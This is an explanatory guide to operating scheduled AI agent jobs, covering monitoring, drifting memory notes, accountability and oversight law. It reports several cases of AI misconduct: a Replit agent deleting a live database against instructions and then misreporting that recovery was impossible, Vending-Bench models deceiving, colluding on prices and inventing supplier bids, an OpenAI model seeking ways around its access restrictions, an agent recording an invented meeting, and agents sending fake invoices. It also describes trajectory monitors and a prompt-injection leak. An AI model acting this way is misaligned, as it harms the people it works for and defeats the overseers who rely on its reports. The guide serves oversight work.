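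Grouping related alarms also helps, since a single expired password can stop twenty runs. GitHub can collect failure reports under one parent issue if owners turn this on. Owners can also silence whole categories of failure, such as temporary errors from the AI provider. One of GitHub's examples silences reports of incomplete tasks to avoid noise from infrastructure faults. That is risky, because this category includes runs in which the agent reported that it couldn't do the job.

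The team won't know that its detector catches 75% of exceptions unless it also looks for the ones the detector missed. Only one of the 177 unflagged runs contains a missed exception, so a person who reads 20 of them a week would need about nine weeks on average to find an example. A quicker method is to create exceptions on purpose, by removing an input file or revoking a password in a test run, and see whether the alarm goes off.

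### Quiet failures behind a green status

According to Anthropic's documentation, a green status in Claude Code's list of runs means only that the session started and ended without an infrastructure error. If network rules block a site the agent needs, the status can still be green, and the blocked request appears only in the transcript.

An alarm that looks for errors won't catch a quiet failure, so the owner has to check for the intended effect. ABC Legal's agent that delivers court documents is a good candidate for this kind of check. After each run, a script could list the files on the customer's server and compare them with the day's report of matching jobs. If the report has 31 jobs and the server has 28 new documents, someone needs to look, even if the agent reports success. The count doesn't show that each file contains the right document, so a person still needs to read a sample.

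GitHub also records an agent's request before carrying it out, and the identifier the agent receives confirms only that the request was recorded. The agent can make a later request go ahead only if an earlier one succeeded. In the documentation job, the log entry could depend on the issue that carries a question to the editor, so that if GitHub failed to create the issue, the log wouldn't move past the change. The agent has to specify this dependency itself, so the instructions should require it.

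Some failures leave no run to inspect. If the schedule is off, no run takes place, so GitHub can't open an issue about an empty run. As of June 2026, Claude Code dropped GitHub events above an hourly limit, so a job triggered by new pull requests could miss some of them without recording a failed run.

The remedy is an alert for a missing result, called a dead man's switch. For the documentation job, a script could check the log at eight every Monday and post a warning if there is no new entry. Checking at eight allows for the job starting late and gives the team an hour before the editor arrives. The script should run on a different service from the agent, because an outage or expired login could otherwise stop both.

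Limits on volume and cost catch runs that do far too much. One of Microsoft's sample tasks compares the day's cloud spending with the seven-day average and flags any group of resources that has risen by more than 20%. How well this works depends on how much spending normally varies. Suppose a company has 30 groups, and each group's daily spending independently follows a normal distribution around a steady average, with a standard deviation of 10% of that average. Each group would have a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit on an ordinary day, so the company would get at least one false alarm on about half of all days. Raising the limit to 30% would cut that to about 4% of days, but would miss smaller real increases.

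A lower limit catches an agent that does too little. If an average of two code changes a week affect the manual, and they arrive at random, about 14% of weeks will have none, so one empty week is weak evidence of a problem. Three in a row would happen by chance only about once in nine years, so that is a good point for an alert. Holidays can also produce empty weeks, so the alert should include how many code changes the agent read.

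Hard caps can cause quiet failures. By default, GitHub allows an agent five labelling requests per run. If twelve new issues arrive overnight and each needs its own request, seven will be left unlabelled. They may stay unlabelled if the next run covers only newer issues. Reaching a cap should therefore trigger its own alert.

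## What goes wrong when a job runs for weeks?

Most checks on the documentation job cover one run at a time. The tests, the grader and the editor all check that Monday's pull request, and only the script that counts empty weeks compares runs from different weeks. A fault that develops over several runs can therefore pass every check, especially if the agent carries information from one run to the next.

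### A false note and four good runs

The original job has almost no memory because its log holds little more than the last code change a run checked. Suppose the team lets the agent save notes in the log too, so it doesn't have to work out the same things every week. In the first week, the agent finds a code comment that calls one part of the `sync` command an "internal helper". It mistakes this for a description of the whole command and saves a note that customers don't use `sync`, even though the manual has a chapter about the command.

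| Week | Relevant code change | What the agent does | Why the run looks acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programmers tidy the code for `sync` without changing what it does | Marks the change "no effect on the manual" and saves the false note | The verdict is right, and so are five corrections elsewhere |
| 2 | `sync` now runs once a day instead of once an hour | Relies on the note and marks the change "no effect" | Four good corrections, and every test passes |
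| 3 | `sync` now deletes local files that are missing from the server | Marks the change "no effect" and expands the note: "Skip the `sync` folder. Confirmed in three runs." | Two good corrections |
| 4 | A change in the `sync` folder alters how customers sign in | Skips it with the rest of the folder | Six good corrections, at a lower cost than usual |

All four runs end normally, account for every code change and make only correct edits. But the manual now gives the wrong interval, still says that `sync` never deletes files, and has sign-in instructions that don't work. The expanded note also looks well supported because the agent counted its own reliance on the note as confirmation, but no run checked it.

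A grader that rechecks each change marked "no effect" could catch the mistake in the second week if it searches the manual itself. If it also receives the agent's notes, it may accept the same wrong reason.

False notes accumulate if nobody removes them. If each weekly run has a 2% chance of saving a false note, the chance of at least one in a year is 65%. Later runs would read a false note about 27 times that year on average, counting a run twice if it reads two. Clearing the notes every 13 weeks would reduce that to about six.

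The documentation example is invented, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real agent with a false record in its notes. The agent, which ran a small shop, had spent a night insisting that it was a person. Its notes then described a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff supposedly told it that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never took place, but the agent repeated the explanation to employees, and the false note happened to end the episode.

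### Slow drift and jobs nobody needs

A job can also get worse through changes that people approve. ABC Legal, for example, changes its prompts weekly. If each change lowered the share of errors an agent finds by half a percentage point, nobody could detect the drop in one week's results, but in a year the share would fall from 90% to 64%. To notice the decline, the team has to compare the current prompt with a much older one on the same material.

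An agent can duplicate its own work or another agent's. Bloomberg's code-improvement agent repeated its own unreviewed work, which the documentation job avoids by looking for its own open pull requests. That check doesn't cover other agents' work, so if the support team schedules an agent to fix pages that customers complain about, both agents may rewrite the same passage. A shared list showing each job's owner and the files it may change would probably prevent most of this overlap.

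Success criteria can go out of date while the agent keeps meeting them. The documentation job is set up for a manual that covers only the current version of the program. If the company starts supporting versions 4 and 5 side by side, a correction that is right for version 5 can mislead customers on version 4 and still pass all four machine checks.

The job may outlast the need for the manual. If the company moves its help text into the program, the old manual may stay online with few readers. The agent would still correct it every Monday, and the editor would still review each pull request. Zhu and Cai distinguish lasting memory from lasting authority, and an unneeded job keeps both. Its key can still give access to the private `product` repository after everyone has stopped paying attention to the job.

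### Two years of AI shopkeepers

The best-documented long trials come from Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Their first shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

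| Trial | Time | Models | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | About a month in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money |
| Project Vend, phase two | Later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few weeks with a negative profit margin by the end |
| Andon Market, a street-level shop | Since April 2026 | Several, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Balance down from $100,000 to $61,186 after five months |

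In phase one, Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss and passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It also gave an employee discount even though about 99% of its customers were employees, as one customer pointed out. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes. It was offering them again within days, so someone who read only the announcement would have thought the problem was solved.

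Anthropic described phase two in December, in a second report also called *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check suppliers' prices in a web browser, track customers in a database and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to research the price and delivery time before answering each new product request. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

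Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the lost revenue may have moved to those categories. Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, and Anthropic suspects the shop improved despite Seymour. Another agent, which had the separate job of making custom merchandise, was more successful.

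These results came from an office where, according to Anthropic, employees had started to tire of pushing for deals. Futurism reports that when Wall Street Journal reporters took over the testing, an agent that started with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

An AI agent called Luna manages the stock, prices and staff at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the shop's revenue in the first five months was about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs paid for the AI alone.

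Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* reports that Luna excused each late arrival separately and issued no warning. Most of its replies were ones a considerate manager might send about a single late arrival. After the researchers told Luna to search its memory for the handbook, it proposed a verbal warning. They then told it that formal conversations had already happened, and it recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed that recommendation and carried it out.

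Andon Labs had an automatic monitor that compared Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerted staff to violations. Luna wrote the handbook containing the attendance policy later, so the monitor may not have covered it. The policy's limit was three late arrivals in 30 days, which a simple count would have detected.

### Better models or better procedures?

Project Vend can't separate the effect of a newer model from the effect of better procedures, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions in overlapping steps. Anthropic counts the mandatory research among the most effective changes. It also credits firmer prompts with reducing unwise discounts and stopping the two agents from chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". These are procedural fixes, but a newer model may also have followed the procedures better.

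Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* isolates the effect of the model better, because every model runs the same simulated business. Each starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and has a year to make money from a vending machine. Suppliers may overcharge, deliveries may come late, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the average final bank balance across five runs.

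GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench 2 with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The gap between the two Claude models is far smaller than the margins of error Andon Labs gives for their scores, so it doesn't show that Opus 5 is better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, about four times Astra's result. The estimate isn't based on the score of a person who took the test.

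Better models seem to have fixed one kind of long-run failure. When Andon Labs launched the first version of the test in late 2024, every model failed, and the best one emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*. The leading models now use their tools at a steady rate through the whole simulated year.

Some problems remain with newer models. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). A procedure for counting late arrivals and rechecking the handbook would have helped either model.

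Success in a simulation is also weak evidence of how an agent will do with live accounts. Zhu and Cai write that published benchmarks tend to miss incidents that develop over time. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. One had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and another had been idle for over 40 hours straight. This is a small company's account of three days, and the agents had almost no procedures to follow, so it can't show how they would do in a well-defined weekly job.

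### A new model can behave differently

An owner who moves a job to a newer model may get better results but worse conduct, or the reverse. Andon Labs had found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 deceived others and sought power to win at Vending-Bench. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less. The model still agreed with rival agents to keep prices high, though less often than its predecessors. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models' conduct.

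A reviewer who checked only the bank balance would have missed these changes in conduct. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The article attributes Opus 5's $11,182 to a competitive test, but the figure matches Andon Labs' leaderboard for agents working alone, so it isn't clear how much this conduct added to the score. In either version, an unpaid refund leaves more money in the account. The test's instructions tell the agent it will be judged only on its bank balance, and a company that judged a real job the same way would reward the agent for ignoring customers.

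### From single actions to whole sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model repeatedly looked for ways around restrictions on its access. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not predicted this behavior, and OpenAI paused the model's use.

Many of the usual controls, such as step approval, check one action at a time. Each action in a long series can pass these checks even if the series leads to something the user would never have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that checks the whole *trajectory*, the sequence of actions in a session, for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

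OpenAI also trained the model to retain instructions better, because its models were worse at this during long sessions. The training helped keep their behaviour within bounds. The company also built new evaluations from the incidents and made it easier for users to inspect a long session.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The account gives no counts or false-alarm rate. Replaying known incidents also can't show how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure. The model's behaviour varies too, so it may not repeat the original mistake in a replay.

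Monitoring a weekly job requires reading more than one session. In the documentation job, a monitor that read only the fourth week's session would see an agent following a saved note. It would also have to read the first week's session to detect that the note was wrong.

### Keeping a job in order

To make false notes easier to catch, the team can store the agent's notes in a repository and require approval for each change, as ABC Legal does with its agents' memory. Each note should have a date and a link to its evidence. The person approving changes would then see "Skip the `sync` folder" as a new line, with a link to a comment about only one helper. The record of each run should also list the versions of the model, instructions and notes the run used, so that the team can find the runs that a bad note affected.

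Anthropic offers a partly automated alternative called dreaming, a scheduled process that reads past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and reorganizes an agent's memory. The owner can review the changes first or let dreaming make them automatically. The legal software company Harvey reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests, so its agents must have been completing fewer than 17% of the tasks before. Anthropic doesn't report how often dreaming removes true notes or keeps false ones. If dreaming treats repetition as evidence, it might make the note about `sync` permanent, so reviewing its changes is safer.

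A fixed test set helps the team compare models. The documentation team could save the work from a dozen past weeks for which it knows every correction the manual needed, including some the agent missed at the time. It should run the set again before each change of model. Suppose there are 60 known corrections, and the old model finds 54 and the new one 48. The new model misses eight that the old one found and finds two that the old one missed. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine. The team would learn more from reading the eight misses than from comparing the totals. If all eight are sentences that don't name the changed command, the new model probably relies too much on text search.

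The test set should also include mistakes from real runs, as OpenAI's new evaluations do. One test could start with the false `sync` note in memory and check whether the agent verifies it. The team should add tests as the product changes, or the agent may keep passing tests based on an outdated manual. If the team keeps the old tests separate from the new ones, it can still compare scores over time.

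Trend charts can reveal a gradual change if they divide the work finely enough. A chart of weekly corrections would show little during the four runs, because the agent kept correcting other pages. A chart by folder would show that changes to `sync` had stopped producing corrections. If one in five of these changes used to require a correction, fourteen in a row without one would happen by chance about 4% of the time. That is a reasonable point for someone to check, but with only a few such changes a week, reaching it could take a month. The team could also chart cost, run time and the share of edits the editor rejects. A falling cost may mean that the agent has become more efficient or that it has stopped reading something.

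Charts can't show that the job has the wrong goal, so once a quarter someone other than the owner could check one chapter of the manual against the program from scratch, read every saved note, and compare the permissions and success criteria with what the team now needs. They should also ask whether anyone still uses the manual. At two hours a quarter and $75 an hour, this would cost $600 a year, compared with $780 for reading the weekly pull requests.

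The team could set the job to expire after six months unless its owner renews it, so that someone has to decide whether it should continue. A warning a month earlier would help keep a useful job from stopping unnoticed. The agent's notes can expire too, unless it confirms them again from the code. When a job ends, someone should revoke its keys and remove its connectors, because turning off the schedule may leave them active.

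### A deleted database and a practised recovery

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, said publicly that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database. He had been building an application with the agent for more than a week and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. This was ordinary use rather than a scheduled job, but a scheduled agent with the same access could do the same damage.

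Nothing checked the agent's changes before they reached the live data. Only a written instruction protected the records, and the agent was technically able to ignore it. If the agent had worked on a separate test database, the deletion would have affected only a copy, and a person or a test could have rejected the change before it reached customers. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

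The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. An owner should know how to restore a job's data before anything goes wrong, so that they don't have to rely on what the agent says.

Reverting the documentation job's pull requests wouldn't repair the damage from the false note, because the edits in them were correct and the errors are in passages the agent never touched. The team has to remove the note, reset the log to its position before the first of the four runs, and have the agent check all 160 code changes again. The team can practise this in copies of both repositories. The practice succeeds if the new run corrects the interval, the promise about deleted files and the sign-in instructions, and leaves the earlier good corrections unchanged.

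## Who is responsible for the agent's work, and what oversight does the law require?

After repairing the damage from the false `sync` note, the team still has to work out who should have prevented it. The agent saved the note, but someone allowed it to keep notes, and someone approved four pull requests in a row. The repository's history is the natural place to start, but what it shows depends on which account the agent uses.

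### Whose name is on the work?

According to Anthropic's documentation from June 2026, a Claude Code job belongs to one person's account, not to the team. The agent's code changes appear under that person's GitHub name, and its tickets come from their issue tracker account. GitLab attaches each automation to a project and gives it a *service account*, a login for a program, with its own limited permissions.

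The difference matters when someone investigates an error. Suppose a programmer named Dana owns the documentation job, and a customer finds a bad download link in the manual. If the agent uses Dana's account, the history shows that Dana changed the page on Monday morning. A branch name that begins with `claude/` suggests an agent did it, but the run record that would confirm this is in Dana's account. GitLab promises audit events that separate the agent's work from people's and record who changed the automation. Even then, the account name shows only which job acted, so an investigator needs the session record to learn why.

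If Dana leaves and the company closes her account, her job presumably stops, and a colleague has to rebuild it with their own connectors. If the company forgets to close the account, the agent may keep posting under her name. A job with a service account can keep running after its owner leaves, but perhaps with nobody in charge of it. The company should record a named owner for every service account and choose a successor before the owner's last day.

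Service accounts also make it easier for one person to define a job and approve its results. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. When the agent uses Dana's account, GitHub counts her as the author, so if the repository requires an approval, someone else has to give it. When the agent has its own account, this rule doesn't stop Dana from approving its work, even though she wrote the instructions and may overlook the same things she left out of them. The team has to set its own rule to prevent this, such as requiring approval from an editor who doesn't own the job.

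When an agent uses someone's personal account, it is hard to tell what the agent did, while a service account can hide who authorised the work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) discuss a way to record both the agent and the person in their companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities that grew out of a meeting Singapore organised in May 2026. With *on-behalf-of delegation*, the agent's credentials identify the agent, the person it works for and the actions that person has allowed. Bengio and colleagues recommend that credentials expire and that agents can't pass them on. A scheduled job outlasts the session in which somebody approved it, so the company also has to decide whether the job's credentials should expire, transfer to a new owner or require fresh approval.

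Bengio and colleagues recommend logging a run's inputs, each tool call with its result, and the plans the agent rejected, in a form that reveals tampering. They also cite research in which models' written reasoning didn't always reflect how they had reached an answer, which is another reason to trust the log over the agent's own account. The company should also record what people did, including who approved the result and which version they saw.

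### Who answers for what?

Bengio and colleagues divide the work of managing an agent's risks among the developers of models and agents, cloud platforms, and *deployers* (the organisations that use agents). The table adapts this division to the documentation job and adds two roles within the deploying company.

| Party | In the documentation job | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | The model's behaviour, and notice of important changes to it |
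| Platform | Anthropic and GitHub | Isolation, enforcement of permissions, run records and a way to stop a run |
| Deploying company | The software company | Whether to run the job, which data it can reach, and how much time people get for review |
| Job owner | Dana | The instructions, schedule, connectors and success criteria, and keeping them current |
| Reviewer | The editor | The checks she has agreed to make on each result |

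A single failure can involve every row. Suppose the prompt injection described earlier succeeds, and a private settings file ends up in a public pull request. The model followed an attacker's instruction, and the platform's filters missed it. The company had allowed an agent that reads private code to publish its work, and Dana hadn't noticed the danger. By the time the editor sees the pull request, anyone could have read the file. If the company blames the reviewer for missing the leak, it may not fix the permissions that allowed it.

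The table is a guide to who should prevent which failure. Contracts and liability law determine who compensates a customer, and Bengio and colleagues say that methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures are still at an early stage.

### What makes a sign-off meaningful?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that nearly all of it now falls on users. Products come with instructions to double-check the output but hardly any practical means of doing so. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

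If an agent produces thirty results overnight and each needs twelve minutes of review, a reviewer with one hour can spend only two minutes on each. Her approval will still appear on all thirty. If one is wrong, the record will show that she accepted it, although her manager's decision to allow one hour for six hours of work was more important. Such a review can be worse than none if customers or executives take it as evidence that somebody checked the work.

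This is an objection to underfunded review, not a reason to stop naming reviewers. When anyone on a team can approve a result, each person may assume somebody else has read it. But a company can fairly hold a reviewer to account only for errors she had a reasonable chance of catching. For that she needs enough time, the evidence behind the result and enough knowledge of the subject to judge it. She also needs the authority to reject a result or pause the job without asking the job's owner, and she is unlikely to use that authority if her manager measures her by how many results she clears.

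A sign-off should also state what the reviewer checked. For the documentation job, the editor could write:

> I compared the seven edits with the linked code changes and found no errors. I did not check the 38 changes marked "no effect on the manual" or the links to outside websites.

The editor is now responsible for seven comparisons, and the company knows that nobody has checked the other 38 decisions. It can pay to have them checked or accept the risk, but it would have trouble claiming later that she had approved everything.

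### Binding duties and advice

Companies can mostly decide how people review a scheduled job. Three laws limit that choice when a job affects people's lives: the EU's AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's SB 947, which became law in September 2026. Singapore's guidance covers many more jobs, but companies don't have to follow it.

| Rule | Status | What it covers | When it applies |
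|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding | High-risk AI systems | From December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring; from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Since May 25, 2018 |
| California SB 947 | Binding | Employers' decisions to discipline or dismiss employees | From July 1, 2027 |
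| Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI | Advice | Agents in general | Already published |
| Singapore Consensus, Principle 10 | Advice | Agents in general | Published in July 2026 |

Most routine office and coding jobs fall outside the oversight rules in all three laws, because tasks like correcting a manual or sorting bug reports don't involve important decisions about people. Other duties can still apply. For example, if an agent reads customer records, the company has to follow the rest of the GDPR.

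### The EU AI Act and a job that screens applicants

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems. These include AI used for certain purposes in listed areas, such as employment, education and credit assessment, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to stop the system, decide not to use it, and disregard or reverse its output.

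Article 14 requires oversight to suit the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For high-risk systems, then, the law will require much of what makes a sign-off meaningful. Mitchell and colleagues caution that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but contain little on whether they realistically can.

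These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review, the amendment postponed the date for listed uses, including employment, to December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, lists eleven changes to the Act, none of which alters the content of Article 14. One change also affects owners of ordinary jobs, since every company that uses AI must now take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure a sufficient level, as the Act previously required.

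The Act lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses, so a job that screens applicants would be high-risk even if it ran on the same model and scheduler as the documentation job. Suppose an agent reads the day's applications every night, scores them against the job advertisement and emails rejections to people with low scores. If the emails go out at 2 a.m., the recruiter can't reverse a rejection before the applicant reads it. The company should therefore hold the emails until morning, show the recruiter the passages behind each score, and let her change the result or stop the job.

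An agent that only converts CVs to a standard format might not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants is almost certainly profiling. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

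The company may also take on unexpected duties under Article 25, because an organisation that puts a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use can become its *provider*, the party that must meet the design requirements in Article 14. A manager could cause this just by writing a screening prompt for a general-purpose agent. The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified its scope. Owners of scheduled agents may not be able to rely on this exemption, because a significant change to a system's design ends it, and these agents often get new models and instructions.

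### When is a human gate too nominal for the GDPR?

The GDPR already limits what a company may automate when it screens applicants in the EU, so the company can't wait until December 2027. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble lists online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

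Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so companies should check the current wording.

Adding a person to the process takes a decision outside Article 22 only if that person has real influence on it. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If a recruiter approves an agent's list of 300 proposed rejections in ten minutes, she has spent an average of two seconds on each applicant, which is almost certainly too little.

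A careful review can also leave out the people the agent rejected. Suppose the agent ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter reads the top 40 closely. She makes a real decision about those 40, but the ranking alone has eliminated the other 360. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A court could apply the same reasoning to the ranking. Reading the other 360 applications at five minutes each would take 30 hours, so proper human review may cancel much of the saving from using the agent.

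### California's rule on firing

California's narrower law bars employers from relying solely on an *automated decision system* to discipline or dismiss an employee. According to the official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the term covers AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment in ways that materially affect people. A scheduled agent that reviews attendance records and recommends warnings would probably qualify.

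If an employer relies *primarily* on such a system, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the recommendation or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision. When the employer announces the decision, it must give the employee a separate written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the result. The employee can then ask for a description of their data that the system used.

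The dismissal that Luna recommended at Andon Market shows how the law might work. If Andon Labs made such a decision after July 2027 and relied primarily on Luna, the law would require someone to check the recommendation against evidence such as the attendance record. People there did review Luna's recommendation, so the law might mainly add the notice and the employee's right to information.

One weakness is that the reviewer can corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty time clock records an employee as late, the agent's recommendation and the reviewer's check can both rest on that false record. Asking the employee's colleagues would be a more independent check, but the law permits this without requiring it. The law also doesn't define what it means to rely "primarily" on a system. In enforcement proceedings over these rules, once someone has shown that an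 employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it either didn't rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. A dated record of what the reviewer checked would help the employer prove this.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and other remedies are possible. Earlier versions, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, would have let workers sue for damages and get a copy of twelve months of their data. The final law's review requirement doesn't cover hiring, so it wouldn't apply to the applicant-screening job. Some collective agreements and some aviation and defence work are also exempt.

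### Singapore's advice on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, has published a governance framework for agentic AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, the framework asks organisations to require human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users have set. A nightly job that emails sales reports to customers could meet two of these criteria, because nobody can recall a sent email and a sales total might be twice its usual size. In a separate case study, the agency recommends running the stop control on a system that the agent can't alter.

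Principle 10 of the companion report assumes that people can't approve every action in a long run. It accepts approval at checkpoints, monitoring, AI-assisted oversight and *batch review*, and recommends choosing among them according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Many scheduled agents already depend on batch review, since their results accumulate overnight and a person reads them in the morning. Principle 10 also lets an organisation relax its approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable.

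Principle 10 doesn't specify how much evidence of reliability is enough, so one company might relax its review after ten good runs and another after 400. Bengio and colleagues base much of their report on practices that AI companies describe, and they treat the similarity between those practices as a sign of progress. Companies that sell agents may well agree on a practice before anyone has shown that it catches errors. Bengio and colleagues call for research on how well these practices work in real use.

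The binding rules also limit how much autonomy an agent can gain through good performance. Even if an agent had made 1,000 sound disciplinary recommendations, SB 947 would require a person to corroborate the next dismissal based primarily on its output. Under the GDPR, an applicant's right to a human decision doesn't depend on how accurately the agent has assessed other people.
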